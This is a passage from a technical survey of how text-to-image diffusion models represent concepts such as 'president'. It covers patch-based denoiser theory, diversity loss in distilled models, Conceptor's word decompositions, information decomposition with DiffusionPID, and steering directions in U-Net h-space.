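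A training set of two one-pixel images, with values 1 and −1, illustrates this. Suppose the current noisy value is 0.2 at a step where the multipliers for image and noise are 0.8 and 0.6. The formula gives the first image a weight of 0.71 and the second 0.29, so the predicted pixel is 0.42. If the sampler then moves to a step where the multipliers are 0.96 and 0.28, the DDIM update changes 0.2 to 0.34. The first image's weight rises to more than 0.999, so the prediction is now practically a copy of that image.

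Large models do sometimes reproduce training images, but most of their pictures are new, so a real denoiser must fall short of the ideal in a useful way. Kamb and Ganguli propose that two restrictions are responsible in convolutional networks: the output at each pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood (locality), and the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image (equivariance). They derived the best denoiser that obeys these restrictions. It compares each small patch of the noisy image with patches from all the training images, so the new picture is a mosaic of patches that can come from different photographs but agree with their neighbours.

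In the simplest example, the training set has one entirely black image and one entirely white one. An ideal denoiser would reproduce only those two images. A local denoiser with neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 by 3 patch around it, and there are an enormous number of these.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to trained networks and to their formula, then compared the outputs pixel by pixel. The only part of the formula they had fitted to the trained networks was the size of the neighbourhood, which shrinks during generation. On four sets of small images (digits, clothing, everyday objects and celebrity faces), the median $r^2$ for the best-matching network was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. The formula also predicted mistakes such as trousers with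 three legs. These occur because late in generation the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide, too small to show how many legs the whole picture contains.

This theory leaves a gap in the argument from varied samples because it adds another alternative, besides storage and noise, to a structured representation of "president". A model might combine a woman's head from one photograph with a uniform from another if the patches fit at the neck. The picture would pass the test of showing a combination absent from the training set, but the model would not need separate settings for sex and dress to produce it.

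A model that processes images locally can even do better than a standard model at producing new combinations. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) reports that a patch-by-patch model, given the desired locations of objects as input, could draw up to five objects after learning from pictures with one object each. A standard model with the same kind of training drew only one, whatever locations it received.

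However, there are good reasons to doubt that patches explain pictures of presidents in Stable Diffusion. Kamb and Ganguli's main theory covers small convolutional networks that work directly on pixels and have no text prompt. Stable Diffusion works on latents and has attention layers, which let distant parts of the picture influence each other. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a U-Net that had self-attention, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a denoiser that reproduces stored images. But the U-Net often turned the predicted mosaic into a more coherent object, and Kamb and Ganguli have no theory of how attention does this.

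*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) also rejects locality as a complete explanation. Its experiments on denoisers trained on only 1,000 images suggest that neither locality nor the statistics of the data can explain the new pictures without the rest of the architecture.

Agreement between distant parts of a picture is better evidence of an internal representation than novelty is. If a president's hands look as old as the face in picture after picture, something must coordinate them, because small patches chosen independently would not keep matching. But this could be a general mechanism for keeping ages consistent in pictures of people, rather than part of a representation of "president".

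### Low variety in distilled models

The reverse inference, from uniform samples to a missing or poor representation, is also doubtful. By that standard, Stable Diffusion 1.1 would represent most concepts better than FLUX.1-dev, since its GRADE diversity score is much higher. Rassin and colleagues give reason to doubt this ranking. Across the 12 models, variety rose with the share of pictures that GRADE could not classify (a correlation of 0.8), and most of those pictures did not contain the requested object. Some of the apparent variety may therefore accompany failures to follow the prompt, but a correlation across 12 models with different training data and designs cannot establish the cause.

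Distilled models offer a more controlled comparison because they start from the weights of a more varied model. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025) compares SDXL with four distilled versions: SDXL-Turbo, SDXL-Lightning, SDXL-LCM and SDXL-DMD2. It measures variety as the mean pairwise distance between 100 pictures generated from the same prompt. This distance fell from 0.484 in SDXL to 0.347 in a distilled model for a prompt about a person, and from 0.337 to 0.264 on average over five prompts.

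They then trained adapters on SDXL, which are small sets of additional weights that change something specific in the picture, such as a person's age. They added these to the distilled models without further training and measured how much the CLIP score (the match between picture and description, according to CLIP) changed from the original picture to the edited one. The results, as percentage changes, were:

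| Model | Age adapter | Smile adapter | Muscular adapter | Lego adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| SDXL-LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 |

Adapters for watercolour and crayon styles also transferred. Gandikota and Bau show examples of transfer in the other direction, from distilled models to SDXL, except for SDXL-LCM, on which they had trouble training the adapters. They conclude that distillation reduces variety but preserves the representations of concepts.

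Shared weights may be enough to explain the transfer. A layer with weights $W$ multiplies its input $h$ by $W$, and an adapter adds a small change $\Delta W$ to the weights. If distillation has already changed $W$ by $\delta$, the layer computes

$$(W + \delta + \Delta W)\,h = (W + \delta)\,h + \Delta W\,h$$

The adapter's contribution, $\Delta W h$, is about the same as in the original model when the input $h$ is similar. All four distilled models began as SDXL, so we would expect their inputs to be similar. An adapter would probably fail in a model that had the same architecture but was trained independently. Two such networks can perform the same calculation with their internal numbers in a different order, in which case the adapter would change the wrong numbers. Gandikota and Bau do not report testing this.

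This objection still allows the more modest conclusion that SDXL and its distilled versions process people in similar ways, since the inherited structure survived a large loss of variety. A second problem is that the adapter itself may supply part of the representation. Gandikota and Bau also transferred adapters that teach a model to draw a specific new subject from a few photographs. The distilled models had no representation of that subject beforehand, so the adapter must have supplied at least part of it. The successful transfer of the "age" adapter therefore does not prove that the distilled model already had a separate feature for age.

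In their next experiment, which did not use adapters, Gandikota and Bau examined the predicted final image at each step to see when a picture takes shape. In the distilled models, the main structure was in place after the first step, whereas SDXL needed about 30 per cent of its steps to reach the same point. They then ran the first step with SDXL and the remaining three with the distilled model. The average variety rose to 0.350, slightly above the 0.337 for SDXL alone. SDXL alone was still more varied on two of the five prompts, including the one about a person (0.484 against 0.461).

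Some of the gain in variety may come from weaker guidance rather than from SDXL's weights, because the combined method gave the most varied pictures when SDXL used almost no guidance in the first step. Skipping the first distilled step also increased variety but somewhat reduced quality, which suggests that this step had been suppressing differences that the later steps could preserve.

### Restoring variety with a constant adjustment

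Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in SD3-Medium, a diffusion transformer, and tested it more thoroughly. In a version distilled to four steps, they replaced the first step with the original model's steps over the same range of noise, keeping the last three steps, the prompts and the starting noise the same. Diversity, measured with a vision network called DINOv3, rose from 0.2142 to 0.3117 and was higher for 98 of the 100 prompts. Replacing more steps added little, since the first alone provided 91 per cent of the gain.

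The original 28-step model scored only 0.269, so the combination produced more variety than either model alone. Some of the new variation may be of a kind that the original model would not produce, so "restoring" is not quite the right word.

In a swap of this kind, the original model may make all the important decisions while the distilled model only fills in detail. Results from ReSeed, a method Tang and colleagues developed next, make this less likely. ReSeed adds the same 72,192 numbers, equivalent to 0.0036 per cent of the model's parameters, to the distilled model's activations during the first step, whatever the prompt or seed. It leaves the existing weights unchanged. This raised diversity to 0.2936 without using the original model during generation, although two measures of how much people would like the pictures fell by 0.7 and 1.5 per cent.

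The added numbers contain no information about individual seeds, so they cannot specify which seeds should give an old president and which a young one. The distilled model's own weights must turn different noise into different pictures. Compared with the swap, this is better evidence that the model could still produce varied pictures and that the first step had been hiding this ability.

Both experiments measured general visual distance, not how often a restored picture showed a woman, a uniform or an older face. Gandikota and Bau acknowledge that the effect on the range of concepts and compositions needs further study. For "president", the extra variety could be mostly new backgrounds and camera angles.

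### Guidance and prompt length

Variety can also change while the weights stay the same. Teotia and colleagues ran Flow-Int at guidance scales of 2.0, 5.0 and 7.5. As the scale rose, the score for variety without explicit requests fell from 0.839 to 0.809 and then 0.802, while the score for drawing attributes on request rose from 0.261 to 0.309 and then 0.315. If variety were the sign of a good representation, these results would mean that the representation got worse while the model got better at drawing attributes on request.

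Long prompts also reduce variety. Ruan and colleagues wrote prompts of 250 to 450 words and compared pictures generated from the full text, the first three sentences and the first sentence alone. With six seeds for each prompt, longer prompts gave lower Vendi scores in all the models they tested, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. Some reduction is expected, because a prompt that specifies a blue suit rules out other clothes. But the pictures also became more alike in details the prompt did not mention, such as hairstyle and background.

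Ruan and colleagues attribute the reduction to additional information, which they say lowers entropy. This is true on average but not for every addition. For example, "a president at a costume party" might well produce more varied clothes than "a president". Their measurements are therefore more informative than the general principle, especially about details the prompt doesn't specify.

These effects make comparisons between models risky. If one model runs at a guidance scale of 3 with a five-word prompt and another at 7 with a paragraph of instructions, the difference in the variety of their images may have nothing to do with how they represent the concept.

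### What varied samples do support

With open weights, a fixed prompt and known settings, varied samples support the limited conclusion that the model has learned which attributes tend to vary in its training pictures and roughly how often each value occurs, and that it can turn random noise into pictures with those attributes. If the generated pictures are not copies of training images and distant parts of each picture are consistent, simple storage and the recombination of small patches are also poor explanations.

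A thousand pictures without a woman in uniform limit how often the model is likely to draw one, but they don't show whether it can. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent samples is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls below 5 per cent once $p$ exceeds about 0.003. The model therefore probably draws a woman in uniform fewer than three times in a thousand.

Counting combinations of attributes reveals more about the representation's structure than counting each attribute separately. If uniforms are equally common among male and female presidents, and among old and young ones, the model is not simply switching between a few fixed people. If the attributes always change together, the model may represent them as a single unit, or the training photographs may have contained only that combination. In either case, it is sensible to begin an intervention with the attributes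 that vary between samples.

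## Decomposing "president" into words

Samples show which attributes of a president vary, but not what the word "president" contributes to the pictures. One way to find out is to look for other words that could replace it. If a mixture of "Obama", "suit" and "flag" produced the same pictures as "president" from the same seeds, the mixture would be a candidate description of the concept. Chefer and colleagues developed Conceptor, a method for finding such mixtures, and applied it mainly to Stable Diffusion 2.1. From the results, they concluded that the model represents "a president" mostly through well-known presidents.

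### How Conceptor finds the words

Conceptor starts with 100 pictures that the model generates from "a photo of a president". To find words that might describe them, it uses CLIP to select the 5,000 tokens most similar to the average picture from the text encoder's vocabulary of roughly 50,000.

A small network then gives each remaining token a weight. Its input is the token's word embedding $w_i$, which has 1,024 numbers in this model:

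$$\alpha_i = f(w_i) = \sigma\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 w_i)\big)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are linear mappings that the network learns. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with 0, so no token can have a negative weight. The program multiplies each embedding by its weight and adds up the results:

$$w^*_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(w_i)\,w_i$$

This sum has the same number of dimensions as an ordinary word embedding, so it can replace "president" in the prompt as a made-up word.

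Training uses Stable Diffusion's own loss on the pictures of presidents, with the made-up word in the caption, but it changes only the small network:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(w^*_N)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

A word gains weight if it helps the denoiser reconstruct these 100 pictures. Training runs for at most 500 steps of six pictures each, so the program uses each picture at most about 30 times.

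Nobody could read a mixture of thousands of words, so the final made-up word, $w^*$, contains only the 50 with the largest weights. A second loss encourages these 50 to dominate the full mixture:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = 1 - \cos(w^*,\,w^*_N), \qquad L = L_{\text{rec}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{sparsity}}$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the top 50 words added up to (4, 0), and the others added up to (0, 3). The full mixture would be (4, 3), its cosine with the top-50 sum would be 0.8, and the sparsity loss would be 0.2. After multiplication by 0.001, this adds 0.0002 to the total loss. The choice of word also has only a small effect on the reconstruction error. In one of Chefer and colleagues' tests, the average improvement over a random word was at most about 0.002, so even a small penalty can influence which words the network weights most heavily.

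Both the small network and the sparsity loss improve the reconstructions. For 28 professions, Chefer and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between original pictures and reconstructions, on a scale where 100 means identical. The full method, which keeps 50 words, scored 87.0. It scored 80.3 without the sparsity loss, and 78.0 when they learned the weights directly instead of using the small network. Keeping 10 words gave 82.9 and keeping 100 gave 85.6, so the exact number is not critical, though 10 is too few.

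### The names in "president"

For "president", the leading words included Obama, Trump, Biden, Nixon, Lincoln, Clinton and Washington. Other concepts also produced lists of famous people, such as Tupac, Drake and Eminem for "rapper" and Schubert, Beethoven and Chopin for "composer".

Chefer and colleagues changed the weight of one president's name, "Trump", and generated the picture again. The weight controlled features that resembled Donald Trump's, and when they removed the word, the president looked like Obama. They concluded that the original picture combined features of both men, though this result alone does not show that the model has stored pictures of either.

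They also removed all the famous names from the mixture, and the new pictures matched the originals much less well. But the names dominate the mixture, so removing them takes away much of the made-up word, whatever they stand for. The test needed a control that removed other words with the same total weight, to show whether the names matter beyond their weight. The evidence is a few pictures, without measurements.

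Both tests change the made-up word, not the ordinary prompt. A more direct test would be to subtract a little of the "Trump" embedding from the "president" embedding, but Chefer and colleagues do not report such a test.

A single word in a mixture can control several features at once. In the decomposition of "professor", the weight of "nerdy" controlled the professor's baldness, glasses and suit, as well as the library in the background, so adjusting it could not change the glasses alone. Some changes were more selective. Reducing the weights of words such as "woman", "wife" and "mother" reduced the gender bias in eight pictures of nurses, and Chefer and colleagues report that the method preserved the other features of the scene.

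The presidents' names appeared again in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is the best reason to take them seriously. This version has a different text encoder, trained on different data, with embeddings of 768 numbers instead of 1,024. Its leading words for "president" were "potus", "barackobama", "obama", "nixon", "washington", "realdonaldtrump", "jefferson" and "roosevelt". Several look like social media handles, which occur in the vocabulary as single tokens.

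### Explaining a single picture

The 50 words together describe a hundred pictures, but any one picture may need only a few of them. To find those few, Chefer and colleagues remove one word from the mixture, generate the picture again from the same seed, and compare the result with the original. If the CLIP similarity is above 95, they discard the word permanently. They repeat this through the list until they cannot remove any more words.

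The remaining words can be surprising. For one picture of a snail, only "ladybug" and "winding" remained, and for one of a camel, "giraffe" and "cashmere". The project page by Chefer and colleagues describes a snake that takes its body shape from "hose" and its head and skin texture from "gecko". Another snake picture relied on "twisted" and "gecko", so pictures of the same concept can depend on different words.

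Chefer and colleagues applied the procedure to 100 new pictures for the concept "painter". In 67 of them, the remaining words included at least one famous artist's name, although the prompt named nobody. When they removed the artists' names, the painting in the picture changed entirely or disappeared.

The order of removal could affect this count. Suppose a picture needs either "Monet" or "Impressionism" but not both. If the program tries removing "Monet" first, the picture hardly changes, so the program drops "Monet" and then has to keep "Impressionism". If it tries "Impressionism" first, it keeps "Monet", and the picture counts as one of the 67. Repeating the procedure with the words in random order would show how large this effect is.

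The result for "painter" also seems to depend on the model. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the list starts with Monet and Picasso. The top ten words that Chefer and colleagues report for version 1.4 are "painting", "watercolor", "sketch", "studio", "pastels", "artist", "canvas", "ladders", "oilpainting" and "brush". Artists' names may appear lower on the list, but they are clearly less prominent than presidents' names are for "president".

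### Tests on 188 concepts

A larger evaluation covered 188 concepts: 28 professions, 10 emotions, 10 actions, 10 basic classes such as "bird" and "truck", 30 complex prompts such as "Medieval village life", and 100 random entries from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. For each concept, Chefer and colleagues generated pictures from 100 new seeds, using both the original prompt and its decomposition.

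"The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models" compares Conceptor with six alternatives, including PEZ, which searches for a written prompt that reproduces a set of pictures. Two others use BLIP-2, a captioning model. One ("sentence") writes a single caption for the average of the pictures, and the other ("token") captions each picture and mixes the captions' words according to their frequency.

The other three methods decompose the U-Net's activations instead of looking for words. PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions in which the activations vary most. K-means groups activations into clusters and replaces each activation with the nearest cluster centre. NMF (non-negative matrix factorisation) represents activations as sums of non-negative parts, so Chefer and colleagues had to discard the negative activations. All three methods used 50 components to match Conceptor's 50 words.

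| Method | CLIP similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 86.2 | 0.44 | 9.8 |
| PCA | 83.0 | 0.53 | 19.8 |
| k-means | 82.5 | 0.53 | 21.3 |
| NMF | 80.0 | 0.53 | 21.6 |
| PEZ | 79.1 | 0.56 | 18.2 |
| BLIP-2 sentence | 78.7 | 0.57 | 23.7 |
| BLIP-2 token | 66.3 | 0.60 | 46.6 |

CLIP similarity and LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, compare pictures made from the same seed. FID compares the visual features of two sets of pictures. Even two sets made from the original prompts differ a little, with an FID of 7.1, so Conceptor's 9.8 is close to the best score one could expect.

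Conceptor uses CLIP to choose the 5,000 candidate words and to select the best version of the small network during training. CLIP also provides one of the evaluation scores, so Conceptor may have an advantage on that measure. LPIPS and FID are therefore useful checks, and Conceptor also ranks first on both.

PCA came closest on CLIP similarity, but its components had no clear meaning. When Chefer and colleagues removed them one at a time, most changes were hard to interpret and varied between images. This is evidence against these particular adaptations of PCA, k-means and NMF, but does not show that the activations lack readable features. Yamamoto and colleagues note that later researchers have looked for such features with sparse autoencoders.

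In a user study, people saw six pictures of a concept and chose which of three descriptions best captured all their features. Of 160 responses, 70 per cent were for Conceptor's description, 26.9 per cent for the BLIP-2 sentence and 3.1 per cent for PEZ's. The alternatives had obvious weaknesses. For "rapper", BLIP-2 gave "man, hat, shirt", while PEZ gave "marin, prodigy, sturridge, noneeminem". The study covered only eight concepts, and participants could judge how well the words described the pictures but not whether the model used those words internally.

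"President" is not one of the 188 concepts, although "leader", "politician" and "chief" are. The evidence for "president" is illustrative and consists of word lists from two models and a few pictures. The averages give the method some general support, but results varied a good deal between concepts. Conceptor's CLIP similarity, for example, had a standard deviation of 8.3, so the average is a poor guide to how well the method works for any one concept.

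### Many mixtures for the same vector

A made-up word does not always reveal which words went into it. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, with "Obama" at (1, 0), "Trump" at (0, 1) and "politician" at (1, 1). The vector (2, 2) could then come from any of these mixtures:

$$t\,(1,0) + t\,(0,1) + (2-t)\,(1,1) = (2,2), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2$$

The mixture contains only "politician" at $t = 0$ and only "Obama" and "Trump" at $t = 2$. The model receives the same two numbers and produces the same pictures in both cases, but a reader would infer a general category from the first list and two famous people from the second.

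Conceptor has 5,000 candidate words and embeddings of 1,024 numbers. If the weights were unrestricted, they could change in at least 3,976 independent ways without affecting the vector. Requiring the weights to be non-negative removes some of this freedom. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations of weights give the same vector, but say that the small network and the sparsity loss make the result stable.

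Keeping only 50 words does help. If two different lists of 50 gave the same vector, subtracting one mixture from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 100 embeddings that equals zero. This can't happen if the embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With 1,024 dimensions, a hundred embeddings could easily meet this condition. But Conceptor is optimized for low error on a set of pictures rather than to match an exact vector, and several slightly different vectors, each with its own list of words, may do almost equally well.

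To test stability, Chefer and colleagues ran the method three times for each concept, with different training pictures and a different starting point for the small network. They compared the original list with each of the two new ones and averaged the overlaps:

| Words compared | Concrete concepts | Abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 80.3% | 72.0% |
| Top 25 | 70.7% | 63.8% |
| All 50 | 57.9% | 51.3% |

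The paper describes these as words that all the decompositions share, but each figure is an average of two overlaps with the original list, so fewer words may be common to all three lists. If the original top 10 shares an average of 8.03 words with each new list, as few as about 6 (8.03 + 8.03 − 10) could appear in all three. For the full lists of 50, where the average overlap is 28.96 words, the same calculation gives about 8. The true numbers are probably higher. Chefer and colleagues also point out that the lower-ranked words have small weights and that their test does not count synonyms as matches.

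All three runs also shared the method's built-in biases. One comes from the small network, which calculates a word's weight from its embedding and so tends to give similar weights to words with similar embeddings. If "Obama" helps to reconstruct the pictures, "Nixon" and "Clinton" may gain weight partly because their embeddings are close to that of "Obama". The list of seven names could therefore exaggerate how many presidents influence the pictures.

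In a harder test, Chefer and colleagues changed the method by replacing the reconstruction error with a CLIP-based loss that compares the predicted clean picture with the original. The list for "painter" still included Monet and Picasso, and they concluded that the method was insensitive to the choice of loss. Their lists for "bird" suggest that the choice does matter, since the only word in both printed lists is "finch". One has "kingfisher", "bunting", "bluebird", "starling" and "magpie" near the top, while the other has "teal", "beak", "brown", "stripped" and "dove".

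The first cut to 5,000 words introduces another bias, because a word that affects the denoiser strongly but does not match the pictures according to CLIP can never enter the mixture. Chefer and colleagues use the cut to remove punctuation and other meaningless tokens and to speed up training. They report that, for the professions, taking the 50 words with the highest CLIP similarity gives a much worse reconstruction than Conceptor does, with a score of 80.1 against 87.0. Conceptor therefore does more than pick the words nearest to the pictures, but this comparison does not show what it would find with the whole vocabulary.

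### A description of the prompt or of the pictures

Even when the list of words is stable, it is hard to tell what each word contributes to the image. Conceptor adds the words' embeddings together before the text encoder processes them, so the encoder does not process each word separately. The token "link" on its own produces Link, the video game character, but in the mixture for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides of the picture. Similarly, "Washington" in the mixture for "president" might contribute a man, a city or something that neither meaning suggests.

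Chefer and colleagues accept as a limitation that words change one another's effects, but they also see an advantage in it. Each element has to be a single token, so a phrase such as "palm tree" cannot be one, but the interactions between words mean that a mixture of single tokens can still express more complicated ideas, as in their decomposition of "elegance on a plate". The drawback is that nobody can tell what a word contributes without testing it inside the mixture.

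Some words may have no visible effect. The list for "journalist" includes "jews", which Chefer and colleagues count as a bias that an observer might miss in the pictures. They may be right, but if changing a word's weight makes no visible difference, the word could also be an artifact of the fitting. The list alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

A more fundamental difficulty is that the made-up word can denoise the pictures better than the original prompt. Chefer and colleagues took 100 new pictures for each concept, added fresh noise at every step, and measured the denoiser's error with each of three inputs: the original concept word, Conceptor's made-up word, and a freely optimised vector that didn't have to be a mixture of words. The free vector gave the lowest error, followed by Conceptor's word and then the original word. In one example, denoising with the word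 "nurse" added hats and face masks to a noisy picture that had none, while the made-up word preserved the original features.

Chefer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the made-up word can guide the model better than the original prompt. First, the prompt produced each picture from one particular starting noise, so it need not be the best guide when different noise is added to the picture. Second, the made-up word can be anywhere in a large continuous space, whereas the prompt has to use an existing token. They take the made-up word's success on new pictures as evidence that it captures general features of the concept.

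That conclusion is reasonable for the pictures, but the aim was to explain how the model represents the concept. If the made-up word predicts the pictures better than "president" does, it must give the denoiser something that "president" does not. Guidance might account for part of the difference. Chefer and colleagues used a guidance scale of 7.5, which exaggerates pictures beyond what the model would predict from the prompt alone. The reconstruction loss does not include guidance, so the made-up word may have to include that exaggeration.

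Conceptor also produces sensible word lists for images that did not come from a prompt. Chefer and colleagues applied it to real photographs of a particular dog, a toy sloth and an unusual-looking toy monster. The words for the sloth included "plush", "fluffy", "koala" and "knitted", and those for the monster included "woolly", "muppet", "crab" and "shrimp". The model had not generated these photographs and had no word for that monster, so a meaningful list does not by itself show that the model builds a concept from the listed words.

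The results still depend on the model, since a word gains weight only if it helps this particular denoiser. Conceptor finds a set of words that leads Stable Diffusion to produce pictures like the ones Conceptor was given. The names in "president" are therefore good evidence that, for this model, pictures of "a president" are close to pictures of particular American presidents. It remains an open question whether the model uses anything like "Obama" and "Trump" as intermediate steps between the prompt and the picture.

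### Later searches for words

The free vector in the last comparison denoised best, but people can't interpret it. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined such vectors learned through Stable Diffusion and found them much longer than ordinary word embeddings, with little similarity to related words. Their length may let them overpower the rest of the prompt, which would explain why they combine badly with other words. Conceptor gives up some accuracy to keep its vectors interpretable, although neither of its losses directly limits the length of the mixture.

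Other researchers have tried to recover a readable prompt. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises PEZ and similar methods for optimising continuous vectors that often correspond to no valid token. *EDITOR* (2025) starts from an automatic caption, refines its embedding and uses a separate model to turn the embedding back into text. This should produce more natural sentences, but some of the words can come from the captioning and text models.

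*POET* (2025) is closer to Conceptor's purpose because it looks for what a set of generated pictures has in common. At each step of the search, it replaces the current vectors with the nearest real tokens. In one example, the resulting words included "experienced apostle with beard", "writing manuscript" and "bible". The results generally also include some gibberish.

A mixture of names leaves it unclear which word accounts for which attribute. *CusConcept* (2024) addresses this by having the user choose attribute axes in advance. For a single picture, it learns weights for vocabulary words along each axis and puts whatever remains into a separate vector for the object. With a picture of a president, this could separate "elderly" from "formal", for example, but only if the user had chosen age and dress as axes.

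The causal question is still open in related work on CLIP embeddings. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses a method called GRACE to break these embeddings into named concepts. It acknowledges that the vocabulary may lack some concepts and that words may be unable to express others. It makes no strict causal claim about the model's behaviour, and it states that the earlier methods on its benchmark, which rely on agreement with human judgement, make none either.

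Yamamoto and colleagues criticise methods such as Conceptor for needing a new optimisation for each concept and returning only separate tokens, which can be hard to turn into an explanation. Their own system answers questions about the activations without optimising again for each concept.

### Measuring the contribution of each word

A researcher can also leave the prompt as it is and measure how much each of its words helps the denoiser. Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, do this for Stable Diffusion 2.1. They start with the information that a text $y$ provides about a picture $x$:

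$$i(y;x) = \log\frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)} = \frac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_\lambda,\varnothing)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_\lambda,y)\rVert^2\Big]\,d\lambda$$

Here $x_\lambda$ is the noisy picture and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of its signal-to-noise ratio. If the squared error at some noise level is 0.50 without the text and 0.44 with it, the text reduces the error by 0.06. The formula adds up half of this reduction over all noise levels, and Zawar and colleagues estimate the total from 50 samples.

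The equation is exact only for an ideal denoiser. *CANDOR* (2026) uses a similar comparison of errors to train image generators and describes the comparison's connection to information as heuristic.

Two words can provide the same information, different information, or information that appears only when they occur together. Zawar and colleagues therefore divide the total for two words into four parts:

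$$i(y_1,y_2;x) = r + u_1 + u_2 + s$$

The redundancy $r$ is what the words share, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unique to each word, and the synergy $s$ comes only from the combination. For a picture of a queen with a crown, for example, the redundancy between "queen" and "crown" was concentrated on the crown and the face. The total for each single word is its unique part plus the redundancy, so once $r$ is known, the other parts follow. The definition of redundancy is

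$$r = \min_k\big[-\log p(y_k)\big] - \min_k\big[-\log p(y_k) - i(y_k;x)\big]$$

The probability $p(y_k)$ is how likely the word is before anyone sees the picture. Zawar and colleagues take it from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, so the answer depends on a second model that plays no part in generating the picture.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that "man" provides 3 bits of information about a picture, "president" provides 6, and the two together provide 7. Let $-\log_2 p$ be 10 bits for "president". If "man" is common, with a value of 4 bits, the redundancy is 4 − 1 = 3. If "man" is rare, with a value of 12 bits, the redundancy is 10 − 4 = 6:

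| Part, in bits | "Man" is common | "Man" is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 3 | 6 |
| Unique to "man" | 0 | −3 |
| Unique to "president" | 3 | 0 |
| Synergy | 1 | 4 |

Both columns use the same picture and the same denoiser errors, but the unique information for "man" is negative in the second. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) notes that researchers in this branch of information theory have found redundancy hard to define and to compute.

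Zawar and colleagues looked for gender bias in 188 occupations by measuring the redundancy of each with "male" and "female", scaled from 0 to 1. For "doctor", the redundancy was 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female", while for "teacher" it was 0.098 and 0.419. "Judge" was almost balanced, at 0.304 and 0.286. The averages over all occupations were 0.286 for "male" and 0.194 for "female". The results for individual occupations often match familiar stereotypes, which suggests that the measure detects something real even though it depends on BERT.

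These prompts state the person's sex, whereas "a president" leaves it open. For Conceptor's names, a simpler quantity from the same work may be more useful, the information that one word adds when another is already present:

$$i(y_1;x \mid y_2) = \log p(x \mid y_1,y_2) - \log p(x \mid y_2)$$

With $y_2$ = "president" and $y_1$ = "Obama", this would measure whether adding the name makes an ordinary picture of "a president" easier to denoise. It doesn't require a made-up word or BERT's probabilities. If the value were clearly positive for many pictures, and higher than the values for other politicians' names, that would support the claim that the pictures resemble Obama in particular.

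## Directions of variation within a concept

The word lists of Chefer and colleagues describe whom a generated president resembles, but they are a clumsy tool for making that president ten years older, because one word can control several attributes at once. A direction is a change to a model's internal vectors or weights that alters one attribute by degrees and has the same effect across seeds. In the simplest case, researchers add a multiple of one fixed vector $v$ to an activation $h$:

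$$h' = h + \gamma v$$

If $v$ is a direction for age, $\gamma = 1$ might make the president a little older, $\gamma = 2$ older still, and $\gamma = -1$ younger. A direction in this sense must change the same attribute across presidents, so a vector that ages some and puts others in uniform does not qualify.

### Shifts in the middle of a U-Net

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) looked for such vectors in h-space, the activations at the narrowest point of a U-Net. They used models that took no text prompt and had each learned one kind of picture, such as celebrity faces, dogs or churches, and they left the models' weights unchanged. To find a shift for smiling, they trained a small additional network to produce the shift to add at each early step. They trained it so that the picture's CLIP embedding would change in the same direction as the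 embedding of the text does from "face" to "smiling face". Training took 1,000 pictures and about 20 minutes on three GPUs.

The shift has little effect if it enters the sampler in the ordinary way. A DDIM update uses the predicted noise both for the predicted final image and for the noise it mixes back in, and the two effects nearly cancel. Suppose the shift raises one predicted noise value by 0.1 at step 500. The predicted clean value falls by about 0.34, which lowers the value at step 499 by 0.096, but the extra noise raises it by almost the same amount. The net change is about 0.0005. Kwon and colleagues therefore apply the shift only to the predicted final image:

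$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0(h_t + \Delta h_t) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(h_t)$$

The brackets show which middle-layer activations the U-Net uses for each term. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) also reports a negligible change when the shift enters both terms. But Haas and colleagues, in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, obtained recognisable but weaker edits that way. The cancellation applies to a single small step. The remaining changes can add up over many steps, or with a sampler that takes large ones.

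In the face model, a shift fitted to make one person smile also made other people smile. Averaging the shifts from 20 pictures gave almost the same result, and so did using one average shift for all the edited steps. Scaling the shift changed the strength of the smile. A negative multiple, which had not been used in fitting, moved the expression the other way, and adding the shifts for "young" and "sad" produced both changes. Random shifts of the same size altered the picture only slightly, so disturbing the layer was not enough to produce the smile.

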